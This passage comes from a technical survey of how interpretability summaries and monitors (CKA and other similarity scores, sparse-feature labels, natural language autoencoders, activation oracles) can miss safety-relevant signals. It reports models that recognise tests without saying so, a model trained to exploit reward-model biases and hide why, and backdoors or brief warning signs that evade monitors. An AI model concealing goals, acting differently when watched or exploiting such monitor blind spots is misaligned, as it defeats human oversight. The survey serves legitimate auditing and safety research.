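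The grouping method did far worse on arithmetic. Earlier work had shown that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the result. Across about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had a name that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to a digit or symbol in the question. Even so, when another model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a given supernode, it was right 87% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether the grouping preserves the structure that explains the answer.

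The grouping instructions could also cause the method to miss a backdoor, because they tell the language model to leave out features with no meaningful connection to the prompt and output, and to avoid any group that seems like "an isolated curiosity". The feature for a secret trigger might fit that description. The researchers used their method to search 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia text for interesting mechanisms. An automatic judge selected ten for human review, and two proved interesting. The researchers hadn't planted anything in the graphs, so the search can't show how many important cases it missed.

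Other methods group features by their behaviour instead of their descriptions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) measures how each feature responds to a small set of prompts about chosen concepts, then applies fixed rules to form supernodes. A feature that responds only to a concept missing from the prompts would be hard to place. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin) links features that are active together, using a million tokens of educational web text. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about once in such a sample, too rarely to measure which other features it occurs with.

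### Clusters of conversations with a minimum size

Companies also cluster whole conversations to learn how people use their models, and publish a short summary of each cluster. To protect privacy, they may withhold clusters below a minimum size. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this process on 3,000 synthetic conversations containing planted strings, such as invented email addresses.

When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Two steps eliminated the leaks: withholding clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removing text that looked like personal data. These steps also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a small share of the conversations but a large share of the distinct topics.

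The average coherence of the published clusters rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.662, but this average covers only the clusters that remain, so it doesn't measure what was lost with the others. The minimum size would remove a cluster of ten conversations about building a weapon. If k-means instead put those conversations in a larger chemistry cluster, a summary of that cluster's main topics might not mention them.

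Mehta planted strings in about 60% of the conversations and counted a failure whenever one was published, which is the right test for privacy. To test safety monitoring, a researcher would plant a few conversations about one rare kind of misuse and count a failure if they went unmentioned. A company can reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring by checking small clusters internally before withholding them, but that check can't find a rare group that the clustering has merged into a larger one.

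## Similarity scores used to say whether a model has changed

After fine-tuning a model or trying to make it forget something, a developer wants to know how much it has changed inside. The singular values of the weights can miss most of what fine-tuning did, so many researchers compare activations instead. They run the model from before and after the change on the same inputs and reduce the two sets of activations to a single similarity score. Like principal components, these scores can favour the directions with the most variance, to a degree that depends on the formula.

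### Three formulas

Let X hold the first model's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron, and let Y hold the second model's. Researchers first subtract each column's mean, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the similarity score.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. It starts from XXᵀ, an n-by-n table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, and the corresponding table YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, which works out as

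CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating one model's activations leaves its table unchanged, and multiplying them all by the same number cancels out, so CKA ignores both changes.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is usually the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Correlation doesn't depend on the strength of either signal, so applying an invertible linear map to either model's activations leaves the score unchanged, even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. CCA is useless when the models have more neurons than there are test inputs, because almost any two sets of activations then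 get a perfect score. A variant called projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the first model's activations.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the squared distance that remains:

d = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If the analyst first scales X and Y to have size 1, the distance ignores uniform scaling as well as rotation, and lies between 0 and 2.

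### Three edits to a two-dimensional model

Take again a model whose activations vary independently along two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. The measures respond very differently to three possible edits:

| Edit | CKA | Mean squared CCA correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the second direction | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Rescale the variances to 1 and 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.60 |
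| Reverse the sign of the second direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the deletion, CKA is 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100), or 0.99995. If the later layers used the second direction to decide whether to refuse a request, the deletion would destroy that behaviour but lower the score by only one part in 20,000. In most practical comparisons, the score would vary far more than that between two samples of prompts, so this is a case of dilution.

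The second edit produces the opposite error. If the next layer's weights change to compensate for the rescaling, the network computes exactly what it did before, but CKA is close to zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA that tends to zero.

Reversing a sign is a reflection, which all three measures ignore. If the later layers don't adjust, a model that used the second direction to recognise harmful requests might now refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. The two versions are then an exact collision pair for every measure in the table. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* against applying such measures to a model's outputs for a related reason. Two classifiers that give 100% probability to different classes would count as equivalent, because swapping the classes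 only reorders the columns.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives how much each measure depends on variance. Replacing one principal component with noise of the same variance lowers CKA by roughly that component's share of the summed squared variances. It lowers a measure closely related to Procrustes distance by the component's share of the summed variances. For the weaker direction above, the share is 1/10,001 for CKA and 1/101 for the other measure.

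Cloos and colleagues also took recordings from monkeys' brains and adjusted random noise until its similarity to the recordings was close to 1. On one dataset, the resulting artificial data still carried less information about the monkeys' task than the recordings did, even with a CKA near 1. This shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is, because real models may seldom resemble data built to maximise a score. They also found no single threshold for a good score. On a single dataset, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

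### Deleting components from BERT

The best-known test of these measures is *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). It requires a measure to have specificity, staying small for changes that don't matter, and sensitivity, growing when a change affects what the network can do.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. It compared every layer of one model with every layer of both models and averaged the results over five pairs. Projection-weighted CCA failed because it put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did best. Procrustes distance could tell layers apart despite the change of seed only when they were four or five layers apart.

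To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer's activations, smallest first, and trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With nothing deleted, the probe on the last layer was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the deletion as detected once a measure exceeded its average value for two models with different seeds.

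| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the change, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The percentages depend on the seed baseline as well as on the deletion. A measure can miss a deletion because it responds weakly to it, or because it responds so strongly to a change of seed that its threshold is very high. CKA's misses are more likely due to a weak response, given how well it did on specificity. Projection-weighted CCA, by contrast, responded strongly to changes of seed but even more strongly to deletions.

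The difference between models pretrained with different seeds is also a lenient baseline for checking a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and normally changes activations much less than retraining from scratch, so a serious change could stay far below the threshold. Several harmless fine-tuning runs of similar length would give a stricter baseline.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations. In each set of models, they took the one that did best on some task and checked whether models at a greater measured distance from it also differed more from it in accuracy.

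| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

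The third row complicates the specificity test, because some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against projection-weighted CCA reflected real differences in how the models behave. One hundred models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds ranged from 0% to nearly 60% accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead them. The similarity measures, computed from activations on ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences.

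The last two rows are the most relevant to safety, because auditors often worry about behaviour that appears only on unfamiliar inputs. The models differed on these tests too, but the similarity measures hardly predicted by how much. Ding and colleagues suggest that the differences in accuracy may have been too small, or that variation from two kinds of seed is harder to account for.

### Chance levels and newer measures

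Later work has produced many alternatives, but researchers have not settled on one. *Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Its measure, which compares distances between pairs of inputs, detected the change only after 90.25% of components had been deleted, compared with 99% for CKA. This is an improvement, but the measure is still poorly suited to detecting small changes.

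*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that similarity measures often give conflicting results. The ReSi benchmark shows the same problem on a larger scale. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), ReSi covers 14 architectures, each trained with ten seeds, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For each setting, it tests whether a measure ranks all 45 pairs of models in the same order as a known difference between them, such as a gap in accuracy. A measure's performance depends heavily on the task.

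Raw scores can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA expected between unrelated models grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For d neurons and n inputs, the expected score is about d / (n + d) if activations vary equally in all d directions. With 4,096 neurons, two unrelated models would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers raises it.

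Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer match the other's, and recompute the score many times. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If the analyst searched over layers, the shuffled versions go through the same search. After this correction, much of the evidence that larger models converge on the same overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. In one family of language models, last-layer CKA with vision models still rose with model size after subtracting the shuffled average, though the trend halfway through the models was not statistically significant.

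Shuffling tests only whether two models are related at all. A fine-tuned model is obviously related to its parent, so it would easily pass an auditor's shuffling test even after a dangerous change. Ding's seed baseline is a stricter test, and a baseline of harmless fine-tuning runs would be stricter still.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses a method called Shesha to measure whether different halves of a model's neurons agree on which inputs are alike, a property that CKA ignores by design. Shesha splits the neurons into two random halves, ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each half, and correlates the two rankings. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits, and a score near 1 means the halves agree closely.

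Rotating activations so that each neuron lines up with one principal component lowered the Shesha score from 0.903 to near zero, while CKA with the original stayed at 1.000. An analyst could therefore use Shesha to detect when a probe on selected neurons might give different results with a different selection. It is less useful for detecting weak signals. When Raju added a little noise to the low-variance components, CKA stayed above 0.999 and Shesha hardly changed. Shesha describes a single model, so it doesn't replace a comparison between two. In 170 vision models, it had no consistent relationship with robustness to corrupted images.

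### Has the model forgotten?

Machine unlearning is a good test of what a similarity score can establish. It aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions, without retraining the model from scratch. Developers usually check that the model fails on the material it should forget, but the model might fail because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has it but no longer expresses it.

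In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used CKA to help separate these cases. They put Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, through 100 successive requests to forget text, using training that increases the model's error on that text. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the unwanted text and from 65.5% to 6.2% on text the model was supposed to remember. Brief fine-tuning on the forgotten text raised the two accuracies to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a learning rate six times higher, both accuracies fell to zero, and the same fine-tuning brought back only about 2%.

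Before the fine-tuning, these two models were hard to tell apart by accuracy alone, but CKA with the original model was high for the one that later recovered and persistently low for the other. Fine-tuning on the forgotten text might have retaught that text to the model, but that wouldn't easily explain why accuracy on the other text recovered too. A high CKA was therefore a useful warning that the apparent forgetting was superficial.

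A high CKA score can result from either failed unlearning or very precise unlearning. An ideal unlearning method would remove only the targeted knowledge. If that knowledge occupied a weak direction, CKA would stay near 1, just as it does when the direction with variance 1 disappears from the two-dimensional model. The fine-tuning test distinguishes the two cases.

A low score is also ambiguous. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 classes from an image classifier and compared the result with the original and with a model retrained from scratch without those classes. Every unlearning method left the classifier more similar to the original than to the retrained model, and several seem to have changed little except the last layer. But three methods produced models that were very different from both, which suggests damage rather than successful forgetting.

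Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one requires a baseline for how much models differ between random seeds. Retraining from scratch changes a network's activations even when the data stay the same, whereas the unlearned model inherits the original's weights. Even perfect unlearning might therefore leave a model closer to the original than to the retrained one. The CKA between two models retrained on the reduced data with different seeds would indicate how high a score is realistic.

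Some researchers now build CKA into the definition of success. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, score unlearning by combining F, which is 1 minus the CKA with the original on the forgotten data, and R, the CKA on the retained data:

score = 2FR / (F + R).

They recommend this version when no retrained model is available. With R = 1, removing a decisive but weak direction gives F = 0.00005 and a score of 0.0001, which indicates almost complete failure. Rescaling the two directions on the forgotten data, as in the second edit above, gives F = 0.98 and a score of 0.99, although a linear readout could still recover everything. A developer who optimised this score would therefore have a reason to disturb strong directions, whether or not those directions held the knowledge.

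The choice of inputs matters just as much when testing for a backdoor. If a backdoor changes the activations only when its trigger is present, and no test prompt contains the trigger, the models will match perfectly on every similarity measure.

### Agreement between linear readouts

CKA is still a reasonable measure of what it was designed to measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* describes it as resembling CCA weighted by the variance that each direction explains. This weighting let CKA match corresponding layers across seeds when CCA couldn't, because weak directions often contain noise that differs between training runs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that CKA and Procrustes distance were never designed to establish that two networks use the same mechanism.

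*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the scores a more practical meaning, as measures of how well linear readouts from two models agree. Both readouts are fitted to the same target z, which has one number for each input, with a penalty on large weights. If X and Y are the models' activation matrices, the predictions are XXᵀz and YYᵀz, up to a constant. Their agreement is the product of the two predictions for each input, summed over inputs. Averaging this over random targets and normalising it gives exactly linear CKA. The same calculation gives CCA if the penalty is on large predictions instead of large weights, which lets a readout amplify a weak direction without being penalised for the large weights this requires.

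A high CKA therefore means that the two models support similar linear readouts on average, which is useful for judging whether a new version will suit many ordinary tasks. Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees close agreement on average, but the reverse holds only if the models differ in only a few dimensions.

As with Deshpande's measure for sparse autoencoders, refitted readouts can adapt to a change even when the model's own later layers can't, so their agreement doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similar representations as sufficient for similar function, but "similar" there also depends on which readouts the analyst allows.

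Safety questions are also rarely about the average target. Harvey and colleagues define a worst-case score, the agreement on the target where the two models agree least, but it is not much help when there are more inputs than neurons, because no linear readout can then predict some targets and the score is zero even between a model and itself. They also suggest fixing the target in advance. An auditor could set the target z to +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. If the second direction in the two-dimensional example carried that distinction, the readout from the original model would recover it, but the readout from the edited model would predict zero for every prompt, even though the CKA between the two models is 0.99995.

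## Descriptions in words of features and activations

A similarity score shows how much a model has changed, but not what changed. Descriptions in words are easier to use because a safety team can read them, search them and pass them to another language model. They are also summaries, replacing thousands of numbers with a phrase or a few short paragraphs. Language models write them mainly by giving a sparse feature one label for all texts or by translating one activation at a time.

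### Labels for sparse features

To label a feature, researchers run the model and its sparse autoencoder over a large collection of text and find the passages that activate the feature most. A second language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a phrase that fits them. Another model, the scorer, checks the label by using it to guess which passages in a further set activate the feature.

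If the explainer reads only the 20 strongest passages, weaker passages have no effect on the label. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 100 passages of chemistry homework and weakly active on 900 passages about poisoning someone. The label would be "chemistry homework", although nine-tenths of the passages are about poisoning. The label also can't reflect contexts that are missing from the text collection, so a feature labelled "living room" can turn out not to respond to mentions of living rooms in French.

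A label based only on input text also leaves out what the feature does to the output. Two features could be active on the same requests, with one pushing the model towards refusing and the other towards complying. They would get the same label, so they form a collision pair. Considering outputs as well as inputs reduces this problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose individual neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

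In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this kind of labelling for neurons in GPT-2 and warned about its main weakness, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A label can predict a neuron's activity well by describing something that merely correlates with what the neuron responds to, and it may then fail when the data change.

### How often the labels fit

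*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels that three language models gave to each of 16,384 sparse features from Gemma 2 9B. It drew 20 passages per feature from four levels of activation strength, so that weak activations were included. Three experts each spent about two hours inspecting features, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features.

By these estimates, 45% to 51% of the features had labels that fit. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern, so no label could have described them well. These shares are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier's categories often differed from those in a reference set of 233 features. That set isn't an independent standard, because one of the researchers labelled it with help from a language model.

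On the reference set, a procedure based on automatic scores alone recognised only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern and passed 58% of them as well explained. The procedure may do better on the whole dictionary, since the experts saw many features that the system had selected for being ambiguous.

An analyst who checks features one at a time will miss some faults in their labels. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate by itself, but the first would lead an analyst to wrongly expect the feature to respond to "state". The scorer might not catch this, because it compares activating passages with randomly chosen ones, few of which would contain "state".

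### Translating an activation into text

A fixed label can't describe the way many features combine in a particular activation, so a natural language autoencoder writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

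Both copies first need some idea of what a description looks like. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at the point where the text stops, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Joint training then repeats these steps:

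1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps its wording close to the original style.
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor so that ĥ moves closer to h.

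The usual measure of loss is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. To check whether the final versions used a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This test does not show whether the descriptions are true, because false statements also keep their meaning when paraphrased or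 translated.

Describing activations in words can make information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Since the activations came from that same text, the gain is in usable information. Some of the gain may come from inferences the verbaliser makes while writing the descriptions.

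### False details that help reconstruction

For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The error could help the reconstructor, because the name of a Korean chronicle points to the right topic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction suffered most from losing true claims, then false claims related to the passage, then unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

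This supports Šekrst and Geld's main objection that successful reconstruction shows a text is enough to identify an activation, but doesn't show that the text describes it correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar point and evaluates each claim separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since both are more often true. They also look for evidence from other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to the language of the answer long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with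 responses still in the original language, which is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones directly. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only for 50 steps at the end. This made claims about the text considerably more accurate, but it made the descriptions less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. A judge can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but has no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was planning.

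### What a good reconstruction score can miss

A description can have an FVE of 0.99 and still omit the one detail an auditor needs, just as a principal component can retain 99% of the variance but nothing about deception. Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave far more room for such omissions. The score is also an average over many activations, so failing completely on one in 1,000 would barely change it.

A short text can also hold only a limited amount of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and fluent English carries far fewer. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Many of those bits are probably noise, but different activations must still share descriptions, and the training objective determines which differences the descriptions preserve.

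The reconstruction objective favours descriptions that reduce the squared error most within the available space. A concept with a common name takes only a word or two to describe. A backdoor that depends on an odd combination of punctuation and dates might take a long sentence, which the reconstructor may be unable to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it.

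Descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. These details may have helped reconstruction less than the ones that replaced them.

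Some information may be missing from descriptions because it was never in the activations. One test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved the results, possibly because the task depends on knowing what the model would have done without the hint, which its activations may not represent. In other cases, training rewarded reporting the information, but the verbaliser hadn't yet learned to do so. The choice of layer also matters, since descriptions revealed some secret words more reliably when the verbaliser received activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

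A reader of the description can't tell these cases apart, because it doesn't list what it omits. The residual h − ĥ shows how much is missing, but not in words. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally could treat the lack of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

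### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response as showing awareness if an automatic grader found a reference to testing in at least one description. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

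By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives figures of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

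The researchers can't observe whether the model detects a test, so they changed conditions that should affect whether it does. Adding a vector associated with being tested to the activations raised measured test awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

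These results show that the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that the difference is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing an artificial prompt or a familiar benchmark format would respond in the same way. This distinction may not matter for some safety purposes, since a model could behave differently on artificial prompts without representing them as tests.

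The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be wrongly flagged. But if the model represented the test on only 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only 40% of the time. This may partly explain why, on a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own words did. Sampling isn't the full explanation, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's explicit remarks often didn't reveal this awareness.

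### A hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit biases in reward models, the same kind of model that added chocolate to recipes in the work on supernodes. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 such biases. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

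Agents using a natural language autoencoder could succeed without searching the training data, which agents using earlier tools could not reliably do. They typically prompted the model for something like a recipe and found descriptions that connected its odd response to known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had features for individual biases but didn't reliably help agents find the reason behind them.

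The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented documents, but its verbaliser started from the audited model's weights. The verbaliser might therefore have mentioned the biases because of what those weights contained, not because of the activation it received. A comparison between layers makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, while one for a layer just before the middle mentioned both. An auditor who examined only the later layer could have missed the central finding.

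The advantage also depended on which other tools the agents had. When agents could limit their search to the collection that contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The results call for caution too because the researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, although sparse autoencoders could also have benefited from that change.

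### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations and a question about them, such as whether the assistant is hiding something. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions in a system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

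The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, then tested on versions with planted secrets. Twenty of these versions had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

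These secrets weren't readable in the prompts, so an oracle couldn't find them just by reconstructing the text. Another test used models trained on facts about invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for three open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained versions. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

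Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an oracle doesn't reconstruct the activation, so no score measures what its answer leaves out. Each answer omits whatever the question didn't cover. The question can also suggest a plausible answer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often produced wrong guesses with no indication of uncertainty.

A negative answer can be just as misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original oracle was only 50% accurate at detecting whether a model was flattering the user, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had detected most of the signal and the one-word answer hid it.

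Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out invented answers. In Bauer and colleagues' tests on the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6% without filtering. Keeping only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. The filter therefore removed roughly 60% of the correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. This could suit an auditor who wants a few solid leads, but not a monitor that has to catch every case. Better training also raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0.

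### From research tool to production monitor

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. These translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

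As models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even if they make mistakes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The compute needed to generate full descriptions limits how many a monitor can use. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor built on such descriptions therefore has to select tokens or average their activations, and both methods can miss a warning sign that lasts for only a few words.

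## How to test whether a summary removed a signal

An analyst who finds no warning sign in a summary can't tell from that alone whether the summary removed it, the readout missed it or the model never represented it. The eight summaries lose information in different ways, and researchers exposed the losses with different tests:

| Summary | What it ignores | Kind of loss | Could a better readout recover it? | What exposed the loss |
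|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of attention maps | Which token each value belongs to, and most of the links between tokens | Exact invariance | No | Collision pairs worked out by hand |
| Singular values of weight matrices | Input and output directions | Exact invariance | No | Training networks with fixed singular values |
| Mean score over a long prompt | Which tokens were suspicious, and how many | Dilution | Partly, but better pooling helps more | Attacks placed in very long prompts |
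| Sparse features of an averaged turn | Each token's deviation from the mean | Dilution, and features cut by the sparsity limit | Partly for diluted signals | Rebuilding single tokens from the features |
| Sparse dictionary reconstruction | The residual | Missing or dropped directions | Only if traces survive elsewhere | The same probe on activations and reconstructions |
| Clusters and leading components | Position within a cluster, and weak directions | Merging and dropped directions | No | Putting simplified states back into the model |
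| Similarity scores between models | Rotations, and most changes in weak directions | Exact invariance and dilution | No | Deleting components until a probe failed |
| Descriptions in words | Whatever the text leaves out | Details dropped in training | Sometimes, from the probabilities behind an answer | Models with planted secrets |

An analyst can run these six tests on a new summary, in order. The first needs little more than the summary's formula, while the others need labelled examples, access to the running model or new training.

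### 1. Write down the invariances and build collision pairs

For a linear summary S(x) = Ax, changing the internal state by d leaves the summary the same exactly when Ad = 0. If S reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to 100, at least 3,996 independent changes leave the summary the same. For a smooth nonlinear summary, the matrix of derivatives replaces A for small changes, and a program can follow those changes step by step.

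Most changes to the network's internal state that leave the summary unchanged won't matter. To find the ones that do, the analyst searches among them for the change that most affects the network's behaviour, such as its probability of refusing a request, and runs the network from the altered state. If the behaviour changes, the original and altered states are a collision pair.

Real text might never produce an altered state, so the analyst should also search saved activations for pairs of texts with nearly identical summaries and different behaviour. Such a pair shows that the problem occurs on real texts. It doesn't prove that the signal is gone, because a very good readout might use the small difference between the summaries.

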